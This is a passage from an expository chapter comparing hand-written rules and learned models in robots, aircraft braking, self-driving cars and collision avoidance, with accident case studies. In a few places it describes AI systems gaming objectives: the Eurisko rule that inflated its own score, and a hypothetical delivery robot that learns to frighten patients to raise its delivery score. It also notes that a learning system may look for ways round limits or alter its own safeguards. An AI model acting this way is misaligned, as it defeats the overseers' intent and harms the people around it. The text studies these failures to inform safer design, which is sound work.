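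Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem, asking how a machine could know which of its facts to reconsider. The answer depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, what matters is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that, in principle, anything the machine knows could turn out to be relevant. Faster searching doesn't help with this. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realise that those two things are relevant to the question.

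One reply is that people also overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do. This lowers the standard a machine has to meet, but the designer still has to decide where the machine should stop looking for consequences. A better reply for an engineer is that a useful program doesn't need to think like a person. According to the encyclopedia, the philosophical objections do not affect someone who only wants such a program. It also reports that critics attribute the successes of rule-based AI to its use in narrow fields, such as chess, where the list of things that could matter was fixed beforehand.

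The delivery robot's designer determines what its rules can respond to by choosing its sensors. A robot with no smoke detector will carry insulin towards a fire, and no rule can prevent this, because its inputs are the same as on an ordinary day.

### A prepared response to every situation

If people can't write enough rules, a program might generate them. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that starts from a goal and a description of the robot's possible actions. It produces a *universal plan*, which gives a reaction for each situation that might arise on the way to the goal. Earlier planners produced one sequence of steps, which became useless as soon as something unexpected happened. With a universal plan, the robot repeatedly reads its sensors, looks up the action and carries it out. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation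 and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, notes that such plans are closely related to production systems.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the plan would be too large. A robot with n yes-or-no inputs can face

2^n

situations. Thirty inputs make 1,073,741,824 of them. An expert who approved one response every second, day and night, would need 34 years to get through the list.

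General rules make this list much shorter. A rule with three conditions fixes three of the thirty inputs and leaves the other 27 open, so it covers 134,217,728 situations, or an eighth of the total. Eight such rules, one for each combination of the same three inputs, cover every situation. But exceptions add more rules. If each of the eight rules has three exceptions, each exception has three of its own, and this continues for two more rounds, the designer has 968 rules to write.

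Ginsberg's argument goes further, because he claims that most universal plans have no short description of any kind. He imagines building each plan as a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Even if the robot has only one decision to make, such as whether to move, there are

2^(2^n)

possible plans, since each situation can have either answer. The number of different circuits with g gates and a possible actions is at most

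16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

A circuit with g gates and a actions has 2g + a connections. Each gate can be one of 16 kinds, and each connection can start from any gate or sensor. With thirty sensors and one action, there are far fewer circuits of up to 20 million gates than there are plans, so nearly every plan needs a larger circuit. Each extra sensor roughly doubles the number of gates needed. A modern chip has room for 20 million gates, but with sixty sensors, nearly every plan would need more gates than any chip could hold.

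The weak point in this argument is the phrase "nearly every plan". Most of the plans Ginsberg counts have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, and nobody would want a robot to follow them. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, points out that the same calculation would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images doubles with each added black-or-white pixel. Vision is possible because real scenes have structure that a system can exploit, and Chapman expects real tasks to have such structure too.

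Ginsberg challenged his opponents to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of blocks. His demonstration uses 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways, and the program acts correctly in all of them. It makes its decisions with a circuit of only 152 gates.

Blockhead manages this by ignoring nearly everything. It keeps a few movable markers on blocks in the scene. It finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, reads the letter, and looks for another block with that letter. If anything is on top of that block, Blockhead moves it to the table without reading its letter. Then it puts the matching block in place, moves its marker up to the next letter, and repeats.

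The demonstration refutes the claim that many situations always require a large plan, but it is less convincing about robots in general. The 152 gates depend on a separate visual system to find blocks and read letters, and Chapman gave that system direct access to the program's data about the blocks instead of making it work from images. He calls Blockhead a trivial program for a trivial problem, and concedes that Pengi, the more serious program on which he modelled it, cannot recognise certain kinds of new situation.

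To show why a robot should prepare for interruptions, Schoppers had imagined a baby wandering among the blocks and knocking them over. Ginsberg's best example against prepared responses uses the same baby. Suppose it keeps moving the first block while the builder fetches the second. A person might carry both blocks together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on facts unrelated to the blocks, such as whose baby it is. Blockhead would wrongly ignore these facts because it considers only the blocks.

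Neither side had a general proof until 1996, when Jonsson and Bäckström supplied one in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They constructed a family of planning tasks from logic puzzles and showed that no universal plan for them can at once be small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal can be reached. The proof relies on an assumption about the difficulty of such puzzles that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The result holds even if no action ever undoes anything and each action has at most two conditions. The problem becomes easy if the designer gives up either small size or speed, by storing a huge table that the robot can read quickly or a small planner that may compute for a very long time before each step.

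The proof shows that no method can work for every task, but a particular task, such as one in a hospital corridor, may still be easy. Schoppers defends a compromise in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989). He argues for storing reactions to whole classes of situation, which uses more memory but lets the robot respond faster. Ginsberg never denied that designers could prepare for every reasonably likely event, and perhaps for vaguely likely ones too. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) opens with a distinction he thinks all three of them accept, between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that do so only for some.

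For situations the initial rules don't cover, Ginsberg says we can either let the system work out a new plan or accept that design decisions will limit it permanently. Working out a new plan takes too long when a robot has to avoid a toddler.

### Initial rules and upbringing

A learning system can acquire responses that its designers never wrote. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system that can handle environments its designers did not foresee. They argue that such a system would have to learn, and that with limited time and knowledge it would make mistakes. Its response to a new situation would depend mostly on how experience had shaped its initial motives and knowledge, so even someone with the full source code could not predict its behaviour far ahead. They conclude that mathematical guarantees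 of safety are impossible, and that the best hope is to bring the system up well while it is still as harmless as a baby.

The premise applies to much simpler machines. Suppose two hospitals buy identical delivery robots that learn from their trips. Staff at one hospital step aside whenever the robot approaches, while staff at the other push it out of the way. After a year, the two robots may behave differently in a crowded corridor, and nobody could have predicted the difference from their initial rules.

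However, the argument also counts against upbringing. If nobody can predict how a learning system will act in an unfamiliar situation, nobody can guarantee that its lessons will guide it there. Bieger and colleagues write that until such systems exist, any proposal about their safety rests on weak conjecture, which must include their own. They support it with a comparison to raising children but offer no experiment.

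The initial design also matters more than the comparison with children suggests. When an audience member asked McCarthy whether a program would need twenty years of experience to acquire common sense, he replied that a program can learn only what it can represent. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, an early learning system, improved by adjusting numbers. Some good play depended on recognising a kind of position, and the program could not learn this by adjusting those numbers, however many games it played.

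### Limits that learning can't remove

A designer can use the same fact deliberately to make some actions impossible, whatever the system learns. In the robot, D2 checks every movement before the motors receive power. If a learned model replaces the rules that choose where to go, the engineer can no longer predict the robot's route, but can still guarantee that the motors will not run without a fresh measurement of a clear path. The engineer can prove this by examining only D2 and the wiring.

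The argument from upbringing therefore rules out guarantees about outcomes, but not this kind of guarantee. Bieger and colleagues rely on such limits themselves. They mention confining, monitoring and resetting the system, and they expect its keepers to step in if it acquires resources or harmful skills. Weld and Etzioni's constraints on plans are also limits, though they work only if the planner correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

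A permanent limit may still fail to prevent the harm its author had in mind. If the robot learns from a score that rises with every delivery, it might discover that people get out of the way when it drives straight at them and stops just over a metre short. It would never break D2, but patients on crutches would learn to keep out of the corridor. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, an online discussion from 2011, covers this problem for far more capable systems. Some contributors argue that a system will look for ways round any limit that is separate from its goal, so they would make the limit part of the goal. For the robot, that means lowering the score whenever it frightens someone, which requires a definition of frightening people that a sensor can measure.

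A limit can also fail because the system changes it. The classic case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 to discover new ideas in fields such as mathematics and game strategy. Its rules could change other rules and create new ones, and each rule had a score for how valuable it had proved. By Lenat's account, one rule that the program had created soon reached almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' best ideas. A safeguard among the rules would have been unreliable, because rules had access to the whole program and could have changed the safeguard. Lenat put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it.

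Eurisko supports both sides of the argument. Lenat wrote the first rules himself and did not foresee what they would produce, as Bieger and colleagues would expect. He then added a fixed limit, which he could do because he controlled the computer on which the rules ran. One example can't show that such protection always works, especially against a system that can act outside its own program. The delivery robot should therefore run D2 on a separate processor that the learned model can't write to, with its own connection to the distance sensor. The sensor is then the easiest part to defeat, because anyone can cover it with tape.

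### Restricting the environment

The most successful reply to all these arguments is to change the surroundings until the rules cover them. For example, a passenger lift's controller needs no rule about toddlers, trolleys or drip lines between floors, because the builder has put the lift in a closed shaft. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) accepts that a robot doing a simple task in carefully engineered surroundings may follow a fixed program without checking the effects of its actions. She rejects this for more intelligent systems in unconstrained surroundings.

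If the hospital built the delivery robot a service tunnel with locked doors and its own lift, eight yes-or-no inputs might be enough to describe everything that matters. That would give 256 situations. A nurse, a porter and an engineer could spend a minute discussing what the robot should do in each one and finish in just over four hours. Thirty inputs would give over a billion situations, far too many to discuss individually.

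Writing rules in advance works best where one organisation controls everything the program can encounter. Chess programs have a similar advantage because the rules of the game limit what can appear on the board. XCON came close, since Digital Equipment decided which products it had to configure. But even a program in a closed environment needs new rules when the owner changes what is in that environment, as Digital did with every new product.

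Limiting a system to cases that fit its rules works badly where the system has to take whatever arrives. An emergency department can't choose its patients to fit the rules, and a guard robot can't rely on burglars to behave predictably. NéoGanesh was an intermediate case, since clinicians could choose the patients but not how their lungs would behave.

Someone also has to enforce the restriction. MYCIN's documentation limited the program to certain infections, but it still accepted a case of cholera. The tunnel's locks are better protection than a written limit, but a porter could still wedge a door open. Each door should therefore have a sensor, and the robot should have a rule that stops it if any door is open. Detecting that a person might have entered takes far fewer rules than specifying how the robot should behave around everyone who might enter.

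The tunnel's greatest drawback is that the medicines have to reach a ward full of people. The hospital could end the tunnel at a hatch in the ward's wall, so the robot never meets a patient. But a nurse would then have to walk to the hatch for every delivery, which is some of the work the hospital bought the robot to save.

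## What accidents show about built-in rules

A runway is nearly as well protected as the hospital's tunnel. It is fenced, and aircraft land one at a time, so the rules for braking on it can be short. But no one can control the weather there. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its computers did not register that it had landed.

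That aircraft and the driverless cars in the later cases had built-in conditions and actions much like D1 to D6, though they were not expert systems in the narrow sense. The A320's braking conditions were fixed logic, and the cars combined learned models with decisions engineers had written by hand. Investigators have described some of the built-in conditions and actions in enough detail to show which assumption failed.

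### Warsaw: deciding that the aircraft has landed

An A320 slows down on the ground using spoilers, reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Fully raised spoilers or reverse thrust could make the aircraft crash if they came on in flight, so engineers locked both until it had landed. No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft has landed, so the rules used measurements that normally go with landing. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives them roughly as follows.

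- Spoilers: if the crew has selected them, raise them when both main landing-gear legs are compressed (which takes at least 6,300 kg on each), or when the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust: if the crew has selected it, apply it when both legs are compressed.
- Wheel brakes: allow them when the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculates.

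The pilots leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind and flew about 20 knots faster than usual, because other crews had reported sudden changes of wind. By the time they landed, the wind had swung round behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, but the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds and 755 m later. Meanwhile, the crew tried the wheel brakes and selected reverse thrust, but neither worked. They could not override the lock on the spoilers and reverse thrust. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire, and one pilot and one passenger died.

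The "or" in the spoiler rule gave the computer a second way to detect a landing, but both ways needed firm contact with the runway on both sides. The left wheels didn't have firm contact, and the right ones were probably sliding on a film of water, which can keep a wheel from spinning up to speed. Two conditions that fail for the same reason give little more protection than one.

The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 m more to stop. By a rough estimate from its figures, the aircraft would have stopped about 100 m before the end of the runway if all the braking had begun when the right wheels touched down and had slowed it at the same average rate. The landing therefore probably would not have been fatal without the lock.

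However, the commission names the crew's decisions as the cause and the braking design only as a contributing factor. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, over the limit of 10, and the pilots could still have aborted the landing. The commission accepts that the tower's wind data, which Harper blamed, were out of date, but it adds that the cockpit displays showed the tailwind and the crew did not react. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reverse thrust. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also let a crew deploy the spoilers or reverse thrust by mistake in the air, so the designers would have to weigh that rare danger against the rare landing in which the crew needs the override.

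It was hard even to find out what the braking rules were. According to the commission's account of the flight, the wheel brakes would not work until the wheels reached a speed of 72 knots, but according to its technical section, this condition doesn't apply to them. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's description of the braking system into formal diagrams, which helped to reveal ambiguities and gaps in the description. Such checks are useful, but they would not have revealed that the left landing gear might not compress until nine seconds after the aircraft landed.

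### Tempe: a pedestrian with no expected path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away. It was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in about 40 m, even if it had built up braking as gently as its software required.

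The sensors had therefore detected her in plenty of time. The trouble came in the next four steps, which worked roughly like this:

1. Label each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".
2. Give it a goal that suits the label. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually follow the lane, and an "other" object stays where it is. A pedestrian has a goal only near a crosswalk.
3. If the label changes, ignore the object's earlier positions.
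4. If the object's predicted path crosses the car's, steer or slow down.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | follows the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes between vehicle and other | changes with the label |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | follows the next lane |
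| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. Each new label made the software disregard them.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, contains the well-known finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more exact final report, the software could predict that somebody would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from their measured speed, and only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. It never gave this woman that label. The missing goal was dangerous because the labels were unstable and the third step discarded the evidence that could have made up for that instability.

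The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 0.71 g or a very abrupt change in braking. Another built-in rule then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause also gave the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the rule was to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake hard just to soften the impact. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

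Police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. By a rough calculation, full braking from the moment of the emergency would have stopped it in about the remaining distance. The collision was "unavoidable" partly because of a limit Uber had set.

The emergency rule relied on an attentive operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which left the operator as the only protection against a mistake in the software. It was switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no means of prioritising one command over another.

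Developers usually use learned models to label objects, and the NTSB mentions machine learning as part of such systems in general. The goals, the discarded history and the one-second pause were design decisions. A better learned model might have recognised the woman, but a designer who expected some labels to be wrong could have made the system keep her history whatever the label was.

This was an ordinary situation, unlike the potato in the tail pipe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included jaywalking pedestrians. People at the company knew about jaywalking, but the software did not have that knowledge in a usable form. Uber later changed the software to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian and to keep the history of relabelled objects, and it removed the pause. When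 Uber replayed the crash in a simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This shows that the changes work for this crash, but gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different case.

### San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, so its software had to determine what a car did after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others.

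On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane beside a Cruise car and threw her into its path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, and she was severely injured.

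Two factual errors led to the decision. The software recorded the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. It had lost track of her after the other car struck her, and the robotaxi's body hid much of the space near the bumper from its laser sensors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little reason to pull over.

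A much simpler rule limited the harm. The woman's body held the car back, one front wheel began to spin, and the software treated this as a loss of traction and stopped the car. It might otherwise have driven as far as 100 feet. The rule needed no information about a pedestrian because it responded to a direct sign that the car was not moving as planned.

Koopman argues that after a collision like this the car should not have moved without a person's permission. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona, but the car was already pulling over by the time they were connected. He also describes an earlier failure in a learned part of the system. A model predicted that the woman would leave the car's lane in time, so the car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing it. The prediction was correct, since she reached the next lane before she was hit, but California law requires drivers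 to slow down for people in crosswalks. The designed procedure determined whether the car pulled over or stayed still, although the system may also have used learning to judge where the impact was.

The accounts differ on points that affect the repair. Cruise's recall report says the woman was thrown "onto the ground" in front of a car that braked aggressively. Koopman finds that the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour before it hit her, and that she was at least partly on its bonnet before it ran over her. Cruise said the defect could occur with a pedestrian low on the ground, a description that may be too narrow. It recalled all 950 copies of the software and reported that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the same situation.

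Koopman's evidence comes from two reviews that Cruise commissioned. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that produced one of them had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. According to Cruise, the Californian authorities suspended its permits three weeks after the collision, partly because, they said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

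### People who learn the rules

The weather at Warsaw interfered with the A320's built-in rules by chance, but people can also interfere with such rules deliberately. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco who objected to driverless taxis found that putting a traffic cone on a car's bonnet immobilised it until somebody took the cone away. They needed no access to the software and no technical skill, and they published videos so that others could copy them.

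The car's response was cautious, and quite reasonable for a single unexpected object. Software that finds something on the bonnet can't easily tell whether it is harmless, and Cruise's collision a few months later involved a person on the bonnet. A rule to ignore cones would stop this trick, but protesters could use another object, such as a bucket. A broader rule to ignore anything that stays on the bonnet would be much more dangerous than the protest, because the car could keep driving with a person there.

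Random responses would make the cars harder to exploit, but also harder to test and more alarming for other drivers. It is usually better to keep the cautious response and shorten its effect, for example by sending someone to remove the cone quickly. The company needs staff to do this, and it works less well against a few hundred protesters than against a few.

The delivery robot's revised rules have the same weakness. Suppose two people want to steal the robot and its contents. They wait until it is in a fire exit, then stand in front of it and behind it. D2 makes the robot stop. After five seconds with no free side, the situation meets D6's conditions, so the robot calls a porter and releases its brakes. The thieves push it out of the building and later open the locked drawer with a screwdriver.

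One repair is to reapply the brakes once the robot has left the marked zone and is clear of the doorway, since a thief needs to push it much farther than the few metres an evacuee does. An alarm would also help. The people doing the hazard and operability study would have found this flaw sooner if they had gone through the rules and asked what a person could make the robot do by standing in a particular place. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because testers seldom stand on both sides of a robot and wait.

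### One rule in many cars at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, the usual rule for human drivers, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go on. With so many signals dark, the cars sent far more requests than usual, and some waited a long time for an answer.

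The written rule for dark signals was therefore sensible, and it often worked. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The weakness was in the request for confirmation, which relied on a remote worker being free. Waymo could reasonably expect that as long as signals failed one at a time. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and said it would now change them.

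The hospital could have the same problem with ten robots. One robot that calls a porter waits perhaps five minutes. But suppose a fire alarm makes all ten stop in marked zones and call the same porter. If the porter needs five minutes for each, the last robot waits fifty minutes. Testing one robot ten times would never reveal this, because the porter would be free each time. The designer has to test all ten together, with the number of porters on duty at night.

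After the Cruise collision, Koopman advised waiting for a person's permission, but the power cut shows that such waiting can also cause harm. A car that may have somebody underneath it should wait as long as necessary, because moving could kill them. A car stopped at a dark signal with a clear view causes a different harm by staying there, which it can reduce by proceeding carefully. A designer can account for both cases by letting a request for permission expire after a short time at the dark signal, but never when somebody may be under the car.

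### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the five cases by the fault in the rule that mattered most.

| Case | Input and rule | Action | Assumption that failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | unlock spoilers and reverse thrust when the legs or wheels indicate a landing | braking began late | a landed aircraft presses firmly on both legs or spins its wheels | wrong proxy for the real condition |
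| Tempe | predict movement from an object's label | car kept going | people cross at crosswalks, or have a steady label | missing category |
| Cruise | after a side impact, pull over | car dragged the woman | the car knows what it hit and where | harmful fallback |
| Traffic cones | if something is on the bonnet, stay still | car blocked the street | objects get there by accident | predictable response |
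| Power cut | at a dark signal, sometimes ask a person | cars waited at junctions | few cars ask at the same time | rule safe for one vehicle but not for many |

Most of the cases fit under more than one heading. The Cruise software also used a wrong proxy, because it relied on the recorded side of the impact to decide whether moving was safe. The emergency rule at Tempe was also a harmful fallback, because it handed control to somebody who was not watching, without telling her. Fixing only the cause in the last column would have left these other faults in place.

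The sorting is still useful because each cause calls for a different check. A decision table like ONCOCIN's, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each place it might be, would have had an empty box for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Such a table would not have exposed the fault at Warsaw, because every combination of inputs there had an outcome. To find that fault, the designers needed to check each proxy for situations in which it is false although the real condition is true, such as when the runway is wet and the aircraft is leaning to one side.

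Supposing that the Cruise car's software had misjudged the collision shows how the fallbacks differ. Staying still after a minor bump holds up traffic, whereas pulling over after running over a person can kill them. This comparison favours staying still whenever there is serious doubt, much as D2 requires evidence that the path is clear. Testing predictable responses requires someone to act as a hostile bystander, and testing rules for fleets requires the whole fleet.

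These checks are much easier to devise once the accidents are known. A team that reviewed every proxy in an A320 before 1993 would have produced a long list of unlikely situations, and the conditions at Warsaw might have been somewhere in the middle of it. The gap in the Tempe case is harder to excuse, because the company was already preparing its operators for the situation that its software handled badly.

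### Accidents and rates

Accidents are a badly biased sample of what rules do. Investigators write a long report when somebody dies, but nobody writes one when a spoiler lock prevents a pilot's mistake in the air or a car correctly stays still after a collision. Faults that cause no visible event also get little attention, as with the hospital alerts that stopped for years. The five cases prove that these kinds of failure happen, but not how common each kind is or whether the same machines would have been safer with other rules.

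To calculate a rule's failure rate, we need to count the occasions on which it could have failed. The Warsaw aircraft had made 6,721 flights by the time of the accident, so the lock had presumably worked on thousands of landings, but few of them can have been as fast, wet and lopsided as the accident landing. Uber had made 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, but the relevant count is how many of them involved a person crossing in the dark with a bicycle. If it was only a handful, the software had hardly been tested on that situation.

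Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car struck something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The figures suggest that Uber's cars seldom drove into things, but they don't include the number of miles driven, so nobody can compare the cars with human drivers. They also don't show whether the cars braked in a way that made people run into them.

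NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, had a similar difficulty with Cruise. Its investigation of how the cars behaved near pedestrians drew on two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Four reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't give a rate without the number of pedestrians the cars passed safely.

Deaths are too rare to measure a fleet's death rate quickly. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million. The same arithmetic would have required 300 faultless cases from MYCIN. A single death in a small test fleet is therefore weak evidence about the fleet's long-run death rate, although it can be very strong evidence about a particular rule.

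A fallback action should be judged by how often it is the wrong choice when it is used, not by miles driven. Cruise's rule for pulling over applied only after a collision, so the relevant figure is how often a car that had just hit something pulled over when it should have stayed still. A fleet could drive millions of miles and have only a few dozen collisions. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur, and said the search took that long partly because the circumstances were so rare. Engineers can create these circumstances far more often on a test track by placing a dummy under the bumper and setting the software's record of the impact to the wrong side.

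## Choosing between rules, learned models and a combination

Most designers of machines that act in the world now combine learned models with hand-written rules, as Uber and Cruise did. For each part of the system, they decide whether to specify its behaviour by hand, have a computer work it out, or have one part check another.

### What a designer has to weigh

Tasks that involve perception often require a learned model. Nobody can write if-then rules that recognise a child in a camera image, because the conditions would have to refer to the brightness of individual pixels, which changes whenever the child moves. A learned model can pick up the pattern from thousands of labelled pictures. The delivery robot's D1 avoids the problem by using a distance sensor, but it cannot distinguish a child from a cardboard box.

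| | If-then rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | few examples, but much of an expert's time | many examples, including rare events |
| Perception | poor, unless a sensor supplies ready-made facts | good |
| Change | edit a rule and recheck the rules around it | collect examples, retrain and retest everything |
| Unfamiliar input | often no rule matches | gives an answer anyway |
| Explanation | a record of the rules that fired | numbers that nobody can read directly |
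| Proof | hard in the worst case, often practical | equally hard in the worst case, and usually much larger |

Rules can cover events that have never happened, because they need so little data. An engineer can write a rule about fire exits for a hospital that has never had a fire, while a learned model would need examples of evacuations, probably simulated ones.

The work needed to update rules and learned models is harder to compare. Editing one rule is quick, but about half of XCON's rules changed every year, which kept a team of specialists busy. Adding photographs of a new type of bed to a learned model's training data may take less work than writing rules about it. But retraining may also change the model's output for the old beds, so earlier test results become weak evidence of how well it works.

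Neither approach handles unfamiliar inputs well. When no rule matches, a rule-based system may do nothing without telling anyone, as happened with the amiodarone alert, but designers can at least decide in advance what it should do in that case. A learned model that sorts objects into beds, people and trolleys will put a wheelchair into one of those groups, and its confidence score may be high even if its training data included no wheelchairs.

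### Why proof is hard for both

Checking rules for contradictions can take an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that the same problem arises with neural networks. Wurm studies statements of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Researchers extract such statements to understand trained networks, often by methods that involve chance and approximation, so it is worth checking whether a statement holds for every input.

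The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no unknowns and a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The network has one input for each unknown and one node for each clause, whose value reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy that clause. If there are q clauses with values c₁ to c_q, the output is

max(0, c₁ + … + c_q - (q - 1))

With three clauses, inputs that satisfy only two give at most 2 - 2 = 0, and inputs that satisfy all three can give 3 - 2 = 1. So the statement "the output is always below 1" is true of this network only if the puzzle has no solution. In the worst case, checking such a statement is as hard as solving the puzzle.

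Rules therefore have no advantage in principle, but rule sets are usually much smaller than learned models. The robot has six rules, while a model that recognises objects in camera images may have millions of adjustable numbers. Rules are also easier to repair. If a checker finds that two rules contradict each other, an engineer can read both and find the missing condition. If the checker finds an input that a network gets wrong, no single number in the network is the mistake, so the engineer will probably have to retrain the network and check it again.

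### From TCAS to ACAS X

The best evidence on replacing a large set of rules comes from aviation. Large passenger and cargo aircraft all over the world must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about other aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it decides:

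1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines, and estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both figures are small, work out what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a delay of five seconds.
3. Choose the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

These steps are simple, but many more rules deal with sensor errors, differences in how pilots respond, encounters with several aircraft at once, and when to reverse an instruction.

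In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. If TCAS had detected this and switched the second crew's instruction to a climb, the aircraft would not have collided, but its rules did not allow a reversal in that situation. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this case. Such changes are slow to make, and version 7.1 of TCAS, which contained only a few, took nearly six years to develop and validate.

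In 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, began formal research on a replacement called ACAS X. Its designers model how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, including pilots who respond late, and assign a penalty to each outcome they want to avoid. A computer then works out the action with the lowest expected penalty for every situation and stores it in a table, so the designers don't write rules about when to climb.

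Suppose, for illustration, that a near miss carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction to the pilot carries a penalty of 1. If giving no instruction leaves a 1 in 5,000 chance of a near miss, the expected penalty is 2. If an instruction to climb reduces the chance to 1 in 50,000, the expected penalty is 0.2 for the remaining risk plus 1 for the instruction, or 1.2, so the table selects the instruction to climb. If the original chance were only 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty without an instruction would be 0.5, and the table would select no instruction because any instruction adds at least 1.

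The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the penalties are known, and works backwards one step at a time, which lets it account for every possible path without listing them all. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates once a second where the aircraft probably are and looks up the action in the table.

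ACAS X is not a learned model in the usual sense, because people choose the costs and nobody trains it on examples of good instructions. But the entries in its table are computed rather than written by hand, and there are too many to check one by one. The model may need as many as 10 million situations, and an expert who checked one every second would have to work nonstop for 116 days. The developers draw charts of the table instead. A chart from a simplified version showed that the system sometimes delayed its instruction when two aircraft were almost level with each other. The delay surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years, but it made sense, because waiting a moment shows which aircraft will end up higher and so avoids an instruction that the system would have to reverse.

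### How much better the table did

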